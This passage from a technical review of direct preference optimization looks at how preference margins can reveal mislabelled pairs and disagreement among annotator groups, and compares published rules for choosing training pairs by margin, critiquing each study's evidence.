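When no labels were flipped, the exact margins gave every comparison an estimated chance of being mislabelled of 33% or less. The surrogate margins put that chance above 95% for 193 correctly labelled comparisons. A researcher who trusted the surrogate would have discarded or reversed those comparisons, which were 7% of the dataset.

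Even the exact margins were much better at estimating the overall error rate than at finding individual errors. Of the comparisons ranked as most suspicious by these margins, only 33% had flipped labels when the overall flip rate was 5%, and only 38% when it was 20%. These shares are 6.6 and 1.9 times the overall rates.

Language models don't need this surrogate because they can compute a response's log-probability exactly, but their margins can still be inaccurate. In Yuan's study of financial filings, compressing the model to four bits made some margins more than three times larger, which would move many pairs across any fixed threshold.

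### Random flips and natural errors

The flip results for PLC-DPO, meta-reweighted DPO and RW-DPO come mainly from experiments with planted errors, usually labels flipped at random. Random flips are relatively easy to handle because they don't depend on the content of the responses, so the model can still learn the right pattern from the remaining labels. Annotators' mistakes are often systematic. If annotators tend to pick the longer answer, the model learns to prefer longer answers too, and the wrong labels get large positive margins. In simulations from *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tying the flips to an irrelevant feature increased RW-DPO's error in the direction of the learned preference by about half.

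Some of the best evidence on natural errors predates these methods and comes from separate reward models rather than DPO. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their reward gaps for each pair. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative average, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. The researchers also compared the original labels of validation pairs with GPT-4's. The two agreed on 96% of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps, 54% of those with gaps near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the lowest gaps. Flipping the labels of the 20% of training pairs with the lowest average gaps made those pairs more useful for training.

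GPT-4 may share the reward models' biases, so those figures don't prove that the human labels were wrong. The figures could still help explain why the meta-reweighted method found so little in HH-RLHF. If a quarter of its labels were already wrong, flipping another 40% at random would leave only 55% correct.

In the crystal study, the estimated share of reversed labels among real experts' choices was 5% using the exact margins (95% interval 0.8% to 9.2%), and would have been 20% using the surrogate. The true share is unknown. The experts disagreed with a standard numerical score 21% of the time, so with an estimate of 20%, Okabe and colleagues could have dismissed nearly all of that disagreement as mistakes. They concluded instead that the experts were applying a criterion that the score lacked.

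For DPO itself, Cho and colleagues tested their method on unaltered UltraFeedback pairs, whose labels come from an AI judge. The flipped weight predicted where a separate reward model would disagree with the label, with an AUROC of 0.78. On MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgements per pair, the average tied weight was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they were split and 0.100 when most called the pair a tie. These averages are in the expected order, but they differ too little to classify individual pairs. A more direct test would be to mix the lowest-margin pairs with a random sample and have annotators relabel them without seeing the original labels, as Swayamdipta and colleagues did for their classifier.

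## Margins broken down by group and type of data

Deleting or reversing pairs with negative margins makes sense if their labels are wrong. But a pair can also have a negative margin because its annotator prefers a response that most other annotators reject. Researchers can look for such disagreement by grouping the pairs by type of annotator, opinion on an issue or type of prompt, then plotting the margins for each group.

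The overall average margin can look good even when training has worked poorly for one group. If 900 of 1,000 held-out pairs come from group A and 100 from group B, for example, group B's margins have only a 10% weight in the average.

| Checkpoint | Mean margin, group A | Mean margin, group B | Micro average | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Later | 3.0 | −1.5 | 2.55 | 0.75 |

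The micro average gives each pair equal weight, and the macro average gives each group equal weight. With K groups, N_g pairs in group g, N pairs in total and a mean margin of m̄_g in each group, they are

micro average = Σ (N_g / N) m̄_g

macro average = (1/K) Σ m̄_g

In the example, the micro average nearly triples while group B's mean margin becomes negative. The macro average stays the same, which suggests a problem, but it too would have risen if group A's mean had reached 4. Only the separate group averages reliably show group B's fall.

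### When two groups want opposite answers

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, measured margins for majority and minority opinions. They used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. GPT-3.5 turned the questions into short dialogues and wrote a response for each possible answer. For each pair, they sampled the chosen response in proportion to the popularity of its opinion and the rejected response at random from the other opinions. They then trained two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, with DPO at β = 0.1.

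During training, margins rose on held-out pairs whose chosen response expressed the most common opinion, but stayed negative and kept falling on pairs whose chosen response expressed the least common opinion.

Yao and colleagues explain that conflicting pairs offset each other in the loss. In one example, 71% of Americans answered yes to a question and 29% answered no. A minority pair is a majority pair with the labels swapped, so a margin of m on one is −m on the other. By the log-odds formula, the best margins are +0.91 for the majority and −0.91 for the minority. A negative minority margin is therefore a sign of overfitting only if it is well below −0.91. Further training can't make both margins positive unless the prompt indicates whose opinion the model should express.

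Even perfectly calibrated margins would not make the model express each opinion as often as people hold it. At β = 0.1, a margin of 0.91 shifts the log-odds of "yes" over "no" by 9.1 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 8,800. If the reference model answered yes 71% of the time and no otherwise, the trained model would answer no about once in 22,000 attempts.

In the remedy, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), the model first produces a marker for an opinion, then a response that expresses it. One part of the loss trains the probabilities of the markers to match the survey percentages. The other part is the DPO loss with the chosen response's opinion added to the context. The swapped pairs no longer conflict, because the model learns to prefer a "no" response only after it has produced the marker for "no".

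The table shows results for Pythia-2.8B. The distance is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's distribution of opinions and the survey's, which is zero when they match. The last three columns show how often an AI judge found that the response expressed the opinion the model had just stated.

| Country | Distance, supervised training only | Distance, DPO | Distance, GDPO | Consistent, supervised training only | Consistent, DPO | Consistent, GDPO |
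|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 | 47% | 47% | 58% |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 | 44% | 39% | 57% |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 | 44% | 47% | 59% |

After supervised training, DPO moved the models further from the survey, while GDPO moved them closer. The preference part of the loss barely improved the distribution when used alone, so the improvement came mainly from training directly on the survey percentages.

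GDPO also raised margins for both majority and minority opinions. These margins are not directly comparable with DPO's, because they measure whether the model prefers a response when the context already specifies that response's opinion. A model could have large positive GDPO margins for a minority opinion and still almost never produce that opinion's marker.

GDPO also did best on reviews of 692 films, where the star rating served as the opinion. Its main limitation is that the data must include the opinion behind each preference. Yao and colleagues also trained a separate model for each country. For datasets that lack these opinions, they suggest using a language model to infer them. When they tried this on 300 examples from HH-RLHF, GPT-4o and GPT-4 produced 23 underlying statements, such as a rule against promoting illegal activities.

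### Annotators with different backgrounds

Groups of annotators can also differ without holding opposed opinions. *MixDPO: Modeling Preference Strength for Pluralistic Alignment* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026; another paper uses the name MixDPO for a different method) examined two datasets that record annotators' backgrounds. PRISM has over 1,500 annotators, and Community Alignment had about 3,200 before filtering for English examples. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B with DPO and compared annotators by level of education. In both datasets, education groups with few comparisons tended to have margins below both the micro and macro averages.

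These are policy margins, so they still include the reference model's preferences. A low value could mean that DPO taught the model little about a group's preferences, or that the model already favoured the responses the group rejected. Measuring the margins on the same pairs before DPO would distinguish between these explanations.

The groups were also small. Imai and colleagues evaluated 425 randomly chosen examples per dataset, so a group that supplied 2% of the comparisons would have had about nine examples. If individual policy margins had a standard deviation of 20 nats, the average of nine would have a standard error of nearly 7 nats. Some of the groups' low averages could therefore be due to chance, although the pattern appeared in both datasets.

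Their remedy doesn't use group labels. It replaces the fixed β with a distribution p(β), whose shape the model learns during training. With Δ for the unscaled margin, the loss for a pair is

−log E[ σ(βΔ) ], where β is drawn from p(β)

Averaging over β makes the loss penalize strong disagreement less than DPO does. If β is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, a pair with an unscaled margin of −50 nats has about a seventh of the influence it would have under DPO with β fixed at the mean, 0.1. A pair at +50 nats has over three times the influence it would have under DPO, although both methods give it little.

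On PRISM, MixDPO raised policy margins across demographic groups, as well as both averages. This doesn't show that it helped small groups in particular. A method that keeps pushing pairs whose margins are already large tends to increase margins generally. It also reduces the influence of pairs that strongly contradict the model, which could include minority preferences. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly people feel about a shared idea of quality, not disagreement over what quality is.

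MixDPO's win rates against the supervised model are mixed. For Pythia-2.8B on PRISM, one version of MixDPO won 62.3% of comparisons and DPO won 51.1%. An appendix gives 64.0% and 58.7% for the same settings, which is about half the gain. On HH-RLHF, that version won 58.2%, significantly less than DPO's 69.3%, while the other version did slightly better than DPO.

### Giving more weight to the worst-off group

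If the dataset does record groups, training can respond to them directly. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimize the loss of whichever group has the highest average loss:

minimize over models: max over groups g of L_g

where L_g is the average DPO loss for group g. (The paper abbreviates its method to GRPO, which more often stands for group relative policy optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning method.)

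Each group has a weight. When training uses a pair from a group, the method multiplies that group's weight by the exponential of a constant times the pair's loss, with a correction for group size, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. Groups with high accumulated losses therefore gain influence over the model. The method also adds the group's name or description to the prompt, so the model can learn opposite preferences for different groups.

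Synthetic experiments with two groups and 300 comparisons tested group size and comparison difficulty separately as causes of poor performance. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each pair by the inverse of its group's size achieved much of the robust method's benefit. When the groups were the same size but one had harder comparisons, that weighting had no effect, while the robust method still lowered the worst group's loss.

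Ramesh and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They used a robust version of IPO, the method with a fixed target margin. For each question, the chosen response was the country's most popular answer, so the experiment did not cover minorities within a country. Over five random seeds, the robust version had lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group reward accuracy than ordinary IPO.

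If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two groups that did worst were Egypt, with 570 questions, and Japan, which had the most at 712. China did better with only 309, so a shortage of data does not seem to explain the poor results. The Egyptian and Japanese pairs were probably harder, since the model had already ranked those answers less accurately before preference training.

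Training cannot always reduce a high loss. If annotators in one group agree 75% of the time and those in another agree 90% of the time, the lowest possible expected losses are 0.56 and 0.33. The robust method would keep increasing the first group's weight even if the model had learned both groups' preferences perfectly. Wrong labels concentrated in one group would have the same effect. Ramesh and colleagues suggest a compromise, minimizing a weighted sum of the average loss and the worst group's loss. They also say their method has no significant advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

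### How many examples each value needs

Margins can also be low because a dataset covers many different values. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, analyse a simplified model with K values, such as risk aversion, and equally many examples of each. The model answers every prompt with a single token, and the analysis trains only the output layer. Training on pair i then changes pair j's margin at a rate proportional to

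σ(−mᵢ) · s · (hᵢ · hⱼ)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the model's internal representations of the two prompts. The factor s is 2 if the pairs have the same chosen and rejected tokens, 0 if they have no tokens in common, and −2 if the tokens are the same but swapped. When two prompts look alike to the model, pairs with swapped preferences therefore pull each other's margins down. Adding the group or opinion to the prompt can reduce this interference by making the representations less similar.

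Under the paper's assumptions, every margin grows early in training at a rate between β²/(8K) and 5β²/K, times a constant for training speed, where K is the number of values. Doubling K therefore halves both limits. To test this trend, Im and Li trained all the parameters of Llama-2 on between 1 and 16 personas, each with statements that the persona would or would not make. With more personas, average margins grew more slowly on both training and test statements. A smaller margin after a fixed number of steps may therefore mean only that the data are more varied.

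A later version of the work, *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2025), finds that the examples needed for each value grow logarithmically with the number of values. Ignoring constants, going from 10 values to 100 doubles the requirement per value and so increases the total twentyfold. This is a rule about growth rather than a way to calculate the size of a dataset. With Q examples in each of a value's two clusters (statements that fit it and statements that don't), the simplified error bound in the 2024 version is

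2KQ² · exp( −Q^(1/4) / 6 )

Even for a single value, it drops below 100% only when Q exceeds five billion. The theory also assumes that all values are equally common, so it doesn't predict how much data a minority needs when a majority holds the opposite view.

### Finding the cause of a low group margin

Each possible cause of a low group margin calls for a different check.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
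|---|---|
| Few examples | The gap shrinks after retraining with more pairs from the group, or with more weight on its existing pairs |
| Harder pairs | The model ranked the group's pairs poorly before training, and correcting for group size doesn't help |
| Response length | The gap shrinks in per-token margins or among pairs of similar length |
| Real disagreement | Members of the group agree with one another but disagree with other groups about the same pairs |
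| Wrong labels | Annotators often change their answers when they see the same pairs again |

Longer responses can raise or lower the margin. If training raises the log-probability of each token in the chosen response by 0.1 nats and lowers that of each token in the rejected one by the same amount, a pair of 200-token responses has a summed margin of 4.0 at β = 0.1, while a pair of 50-token responses has a margin of 1.0. But when the model favours the wrong response, greater length can make the margin more negative. Numerical precision can also affect the results. In Yuan's study of financial filings, compressing the model to four bits reversed the order of two preference types.

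Researchers can investigate few examples, harder pairs and differences in length with the existing labels, but they usually need new labels to separate real disagreement from labeling errors.

### Telling mistakes from minority preferences

A method can easily combine annotators' mistakes with sincere preferences that most people don't share. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "minority" for both. The paper fine-tunes image generators on Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of 959,000 human preferences between images. For one pair of images, 25 people were asked which was better, and 18 chose one while 7 chose the other. If any of the 7 had supplied the dataset's only label for that pair, that label would have looked like an error.

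Because real minority labels are hard to identify, Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random to stand in for them. Their method, Adaptive-DPO, compares the current model with a running average of its earlier versions. It calculates c, the average probability that these models give to the opposite label, and s, how much their margins vary. Each pair's loss has the weight

1 / (1 + k · s · c)

where k is a constant. The method also adjusts each pair's target margin. The table shows scores from ImageReward, an automatic judge of images, for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on validation prompts. The model scored −0.15 before preference training.

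| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO for image models | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 |

Adaptive-DPO was much better at every flip rate, and flipped labels were more common among pairs with high values of s · c. But neither the weight nor the experiment distinguishes a mistake from a sincere minority preference. Giving a flipped label less weight is an improvement because the label is wrong by construction, whereas giving less weight to the 7 people who preferred the other image makes the model serve them less well. ImageReward would probably not detect this harm, because it learned from human preferences in general and so tends to reward popular taste.

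Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their flips differ from real minority preferences, which depend on factors such as how hard a pair is to judge. Some obvious errors can also keep nearly their full weight, because s is close to zero when the model disagrees with a label by the same amount at every checkpoint.

Repeated labels could separate labeling errors from disagreement among annotators, which the optimal margin alone can't do. A pair has the same optimal margin whether 90% of annotators prefer response A and 10% of labels are flipped at random, or 82% prefer A and no labels are flipped (see the theory section).

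| | 90% prefer A, 10% mistakes | 82% prefer A, no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A single label favours A | 82% | 82% |
| Two different annotators disagree | 30% | 30% |
| The same annotator gives two different answers | 18% | 0% |

More labels from new people can't distinguish these two cases, but asking the same people again can, if their preferences are stable and they don't answer from memory. As in the relabelling test suggested for DPO in the previous section, the second round should include a random sample of pairs.

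Group labels can help test whether disagreement between annotators is random error. If 18% of all labels favour B because of random error, the share should be about the same in every group. If the share is instead 70% in a group that makes up a fifth of the annotators and 5% among everyone else, random error is no longer a plausible explanation, even though the overall share is still 18%. This comparison requires different groups to judge the same pairs, or at least random samples from the same set. Otherwise, a group that asks about more difficult topics could appear to have unusual preferences.

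A reliable estimate for a single pair requires many labels. If 7 of 25 people prefer the less popular image, the 95% confidence interval for its support runs from about 14% to 48%. Pooling pairs on the same topic requires fewer labels per pair, as long as people disagree about the same thing in each. Even then, a group could consistently misunderstand the instructions, so researchers would also need to ask annotators for their reasons.

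Many existing datasets can't support these checks. About 115 crowd workers labelled HH-RLHF, but the public data don't record who labelled each pair, so researchers using them can't compare margins between annotators or send disputed pairs back to the people who labelled them.

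## Experiments that select training pairs by margin

Without repeated labels or annotator records, a developer may never learn why a pair has an unusual margin, but it may be enough to know whether leaving such pairs out improves the model. Published advice conflicts. Some researchers keep pairs with small margins, because the model can't yet tell the two responses apart and so can learn the most from them. Others keep pairs with large margins, because their labels are more likely to be right. The studies also use different kinds of margin and keep very different amounts of data.

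### Keeping small implicit margins

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that selected pairs before they were labelled. A Llama-3-8B model that had already gone through one round of DPO generated eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, giving 28 possible pairs per prompt. The implicit margin of an unlabelled pair has a size but no sign. The researchers selected the pairs with the smallest margins, those with the largest margins, or a random set, then used a reward model instead of human annotators to label them.

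Training on pairs with small margins gave the highest win rates, and training on pairs with large margins gave the lowest. When the researchers ranked pairs across the whole set, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 lowered the win rate, while adding the 5,000 with the smallest margins to the other 15,000 raised it.

The usual explanation is that a label is more informative when the model is unsure, but the difference here was slight. The implicit reward agreed with the new label on 54–55% of the small-margin pairs and 61–63% of the large-margin ones. A rough calculation from those averages gives about 0.99 bits of information per label for the small-margin pairs and 0.95 for the large-margin ones. Yang and colleagues also suggest that training on large-margin pairs makes the model overfit to pairs it is already confident about. The labels in this experiment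 were correct by definition, so a small margin couldn't indicate a wrong label.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, applied a similar rule to datasets that already had labels. They computed implicit margins with a Llama 3 model that had finished preference training, kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins, and trained a different model on them. The table shows the trained model's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

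| Dataset | Lowest 10% by margin | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (385,000 pairs) | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork (77,000) | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Selecting pairs by margin beats a random 10% by about one point on every dataset. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the sampling error on a win rate of 18% is about 1.4 points, and the gain is credible only because it appears on every dataset. On Skywork, more than half of the improvement over the full dataset came from using less data, since a random 10% also beat it.

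Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on the selected pairs. They report that these models beat those trained on the full dataset in over 67.5% of comparisons, but their table shows this in only 11 of 20, or 55%. On Skywork, accuracy on reasoning pairs fell from 84% with all the data to 61% with the selected tenth. A random tenth did almost as badly, at 63%.

Their theoretical argument doesn't match the selection rule. They argue that pairs with margins near zero produce the largest gradients, but this holds only if no margin is negative. The rule ranks margins by signed value, so the most negative come first. Unless the selector orders more than 90% of pairs correctly, it scores the rejected response above the chosen one in every selected pair. The detection methods described earlier would flag these pairs as possibly mislabelled. The argument also relies on the selector's margins,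 whereas the model being trained starts with a margin of zero on every pair.

Length doesn't explain the gain. The responses selected by margin were about 7% longer than average, but training a reward model on the longest 10% of Skywork pairs gave 73.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for selection by margin and 71.9% for random selection. The choice of model pair used for selection made little difference, as the three pairs tested gave accuracies between 74.9% and 75.9%.

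### Keeping large implicit margins

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, recommend nearly the opposite. Their method, Selective DPO, splits the dataset in half, trains a model with DPO on each half, and measures each model's loss on the other half. It does this for three different splits and keeps the pairs with the lowest average held-out loss. These are in effect the pairs with large implicit margins, because the loss falls as the margin grows. The researchers kept 50% of UltraFeedback and 60% of a smaller dataset, Argilla-7K.

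They first checked that difficulty is a stable property of a pair. For 300 test pairs, they recorded the training step after which the β-scaled margin stayed above 0.4, which corresponds to a confidence of 60%. Models learned the pairs in a similar order across 40 runs with four models and different training subsets. Held-out loss correlated with this order at about 0.93. *Less is More* likewise found a strong correlation between implicit margins from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

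Gao and colleagues report that Selective DPO raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9–16% over standard DPO. Most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, since presenting the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as sorting them. Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. In tests on Argilla-7K, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

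To check whether the hard pairs were simply mislabelled, the researchers flipped the labels of the hardest 40%. Performance didn't recover, so they concluded that label errors were not the main cause. But many of the labels could still have been wrong. If 45% were, flipping every label in the group would leave 55% wrong.

A later comparison did not reproduce the full gain. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared Selective DPO, using its published held-out losses, with their own method under a newer AI judge. For Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO had a higher raw win rate than DPO (30.4% against 16.8%), but a slightly lower one after correction for length (8.9% against 9.4%). The raw gain may have come largely from longer answers. For an instruction-tuned version of the model, Selective DPO's corrected win rate was 3.3%, against 19.5% for DPO. Such a low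 score looks more like the result of a failed run than a fair estimate.

### Removing pairs whose margins fall

A third approach looks at how a pair's margin changes. Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, a paper at the AAAI conference, use the policy margin, summed over tokens. They measure it before training and again with a proxy model trained on the full dataset. They remove a pair if its margin was negative at the start and fell further, then thin out pairs whose margins under the proxy are close to zero. (β-DPO, covered in the next section, filters pairs during training instead.)

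In the main experiments, the method removed only 6% of about 8,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. It also rearranges the remaining pairs so that each batch contains a wider mix of margins. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model it started from, corrected for response length.

| Model | DPO | Filtered | Rearranged | Filtered and rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
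| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.0% | 56.1% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.0% | 53.7% | 53.8% | 54.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 57.1% | 59.1% | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 59.7% | 60.8% |

Rearranging the batches without removing any pairs helped about as much as filtering. Combining the two added at most 1.6 points over rearranging alone, which is hard to distinguish from noise because the raw win rates have a standard error of about 1.75 points. The gain from rearranging is also surprising, because it raised the variance of margins within a batch by only 7–8% over random batches.

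The published formula for the second filtering step seems to have the wrong sign. It keeps a pair with probability

½ [ 1 − tanh( (x − τ) / γ ) ]

where x is the absolute margin, τ = 14 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and γ = 1. As printed, this keeps nearly all pairs below 14 nats and discards nearly all above, whereas the text describes removing small margins. The reported variances imply a standard deviation of about 140 nats. If the distribution were roughly bell-shaped, about 8% of pairs would lie within 14 nats of zero, so removing 6% fits the text and not the formula. Anyone who implemented the printed version would throw away most of the dataset.

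### Combining the external and implicit gaps

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* tries to reconcile the opposing rules. Huang and colleagues treat the external reward gap as the target and the implicit margin as the progress made so far. Their alignment potential score is the difference between the two:

alignment potential = |external reward gap| − |implicit reward margin|

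A pair scores highly if a reward model gives its two responses clearly different rewards but the language model's implicit rewards for them are still close. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, training on the top 40% of pairs by this score gave better results than training on the top 40% by either reward gap alone or on a random 40%.

The absolute values protect against errors by the reward model. For the mislabelled pair in the first section (external gap 6.2, implicit margin −5.5), subtracting the signed values would give 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average. With absolute values, the score is 0.7, below the average of 1.3. GPT-4 also agreed with the reward model's labels more often on the top 10% of pairs chosen with absolute values than on those chosen without them. However, a large implicit margin in the wrong direction lowers the score as if the model had already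 learned the pair, so the method also discards correctly labelled pairs that the model gets badly wrong.

The ranking also depends on β. Suppose one pair has an external gap of 2 and an unscaled implicit margin of 10 nats, and another has a gap of 1 and a margin of 2 nats. At β = 0.1 their scores are 1.0 and 0.8, but at β = 0.5 they are −3 and 0, which reverses their order. Huang and colleagues note that the ranking approaches an ordering by largest external gap as β goes to zero, and by smallest implicit margin as β grows. If the model is still identical to its reference, every DPO margin is zero, so the ranking depends only on the external gap.

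### Selecting by external ratings

Selecting pairs by rating gap requires no further scoring when the dataset already contains ratings. Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings, drew 5,000 pairs from each group, and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each sample. Win rates rose with the rating gap, and because the samples were the same size, the amount of data can't explain the result.

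MixDPO (unrelated to the method of that name in the previous section) keeps the hard pairs but trains on them differently. It first runs DPO on pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, from easy to hard. It then runs supervised training on the chosen responses from the other 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the dataset. This avoids training the model against a rejected response that may be nearly as good as the chosen one.

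For Llama-3-8B, MixDPO's length-corrected win rate was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO. But on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, MixDPO scored 16.6% and DPO scored 20.4%. MixDPO was also sensitive to the threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 on the rating gap, which sends half of the dataset to supervised training, its corrected win rate fell to 3.8%, almost exactly the starting model's rate. The ablation compares different treatments of the same hard pairs, so it doesn't show whether chosen responses from easy pairs would have worked equally well in the supervised phase.

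Selecting pairs with wide rating gaps also tends to raise the quality of the chosen responses. On a scale of 1 to 5, a pair can have a gap of 3 only if its chosen response scores at least 4.

The Direct Nash Optimization experiments in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* mostly removed the link between the score gap in a pair and the quality of the chosen response. GPT-4o rates the model's own responses and a response by GPT-4o from 0 to 6, and the model trains on the resulting pairs with the DPO loss. A chosen response had to score at least 5, so requiring a larger gap could lower the quality of rejected responses but hardly change that of chosen ones. The runs date from 2024, though the paper is from 2026.

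| Minimum rating gap | Pairs | Average chosen rating | Average rejected rating | Win rate, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

Win rates varied by only 2.4 points, and each figure comes from a single run. This doesn't show that the gap has no effect, because the number of pairs also changed by a factor of 82. With 32 pairs per update and one pass over the data, the loosest setting gives roughly 4,600 updates and the strictest gives 57, not counting pairs replayed from earlier rounds. Better pairs could have offset the effect of fewer updates. The share of pairs in which GPT-4o's response was chosen also varied, from 30% to 38%. Still, the model's win rate rose about 6 points from 31.7% with only 1,815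 new pairs, so most of the larger dataset added little.

### Response quality matters more than the gap

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, separated the effect of the gap between chosen and rejected responses from the effect of the chosen response's quality. They used a reward model to score several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, then built six datasets with different combinations of gap and quality. The table orders the datasets by the average score of their chosen responses, where less negative is better.

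| Chosen response's score | External reward gap | Win rate, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

The win rate follows the quality of the chosen responses, and the dataset with the widest gap ranks only third. Better chosen responses raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gaps were similar, while widening the gap raised it by 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

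Their analysis suggests a reason. Suppose that, for each prompt, chosen and rejected responses come independently from the distributions π_c and π_r. The DPO loss is then lowest when

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π_c(y|x) / π_r(y|x) )^(1/β)

This is the log-odds optimum from the theory section, applied to whole distributions. Training raises the probability of a response only if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Making the rejected responses worse mostly changes the chosen-to-rejected ratio for text that is already rare among the chosen responses, so it has little effect on the good answers.

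Pan and colleagues also show that when the model being trained generates the rejected responses itself and β is small, DPO approximates supervised training on the chosen responses. In their test on UltraFeedback, the two methods reached win rates of 37.6% and 35.8%. Rejected responses still matter, however. Replacing the worst ones with fairly good ones, while keeping the best chosen responses, lowered performance by 2.9 points. In the programming experiments described earlier, changing the source of the rejected programs changed the result by 3 points.

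In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) plot each prompt by the mean and variance of its responses' external scores. When a prompt has two responses, ranking by variance is the same as ranking by the size of the gap between their external scores. They scored UltraFeedback responses by similarity to an answer from GPT-4o and trained Llama-3-8B on different thirds of the data.

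| Training data | AlpacaEval win rate, DPO | AlpacaEval win rate, SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random third | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| High variance | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Low variance, any quality | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Low variance, low quality | 11.6% | 5.2% |
| Low variance, high quality | 17.7% | 25.2% |
| All data | 18.2% | 17.5% |

With DPO, selecting pairs for low variance alone was no better than selecting them at random. Adding the quality criterion raised the score by 4 points, close to the full dataset's score. Runs with three random seeds gave similar results for DPO (the paper labels these runs SimPO, but the figures match its DPO results). For Mistral-7B with DPO, every subset scored between 6.7% and 7.2%, so the benefit depends on the model.

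The large SimPO gain should be treated with more caution. Selecting by quality alone gave 4.8%, although many of the highest-quality prompts probably also have low variance and so appear in both subsets. A jump from 4.8% to 25.2% between overlapping subsets could mean that some of these SimPO runs trained poorly.

The high-variance subset did worst here, while Pang and colleagues found that wide rating gaps did best, using the same dataset and model size. The scoring method may explain the difference. Responses vary most in their similarity to a reference answer when a question has one short correct answer. In one example, the right name scored 1.0 and the other responses scored 0.22 or less. A subset full of such questions would prepare a model poorly for a chat benchmark.

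### Which contradictions remain

The selection rules differ in whose margin they use, when they measure it and whether the comparison kept the amount of data equal.

| Study | Margin | When measured | Pairs kept | Compared with equally many pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | implicit | before labelling | smallest | yes |
| Qi and colleagues | implicit, from another model | before training | lowest 10% | yes |
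| Gao and colleagues | implicit, on held-out pairs | after trial DPO runs | highest 50–60% | partly, through checkpoints |
| Ru and colleagues | policy | before and after a trial run | about 94% | no, but nearly equal |
| Huang and colleagues | external minus implicit | before training | top 40% | yes |
| Pang and colleagues | external | from existing ratings | 5,000 per group | yes |
| Lee and colleagues | external | before training | 33% | yes |
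| *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* | external | in each training round | up to 148,764 | no |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from using "margin" for different quantities. External and implicit margins correlate weakly, so the pairs that Pang and colleagues call hard are mostly not those that Qi and colleagues select. A developer could sensibly prefer pairs with a large external margin and a small implicit one, which is the combination that alignment potential measures. The 2024 annotation study is also compatible with advice to avoid suspicious labels, because it obtained a reliable label for each pair after choosing it.

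Controlling for response quality removes much of the remaining case for choosing pairs with wide external gaps. When Pan and colleagues held the chosen responses fixed, a wider gap improved scores by about one point. They did not vary the implicit margin, so their experiments don't show whether it would be more useful than the external gap when quality is equal.

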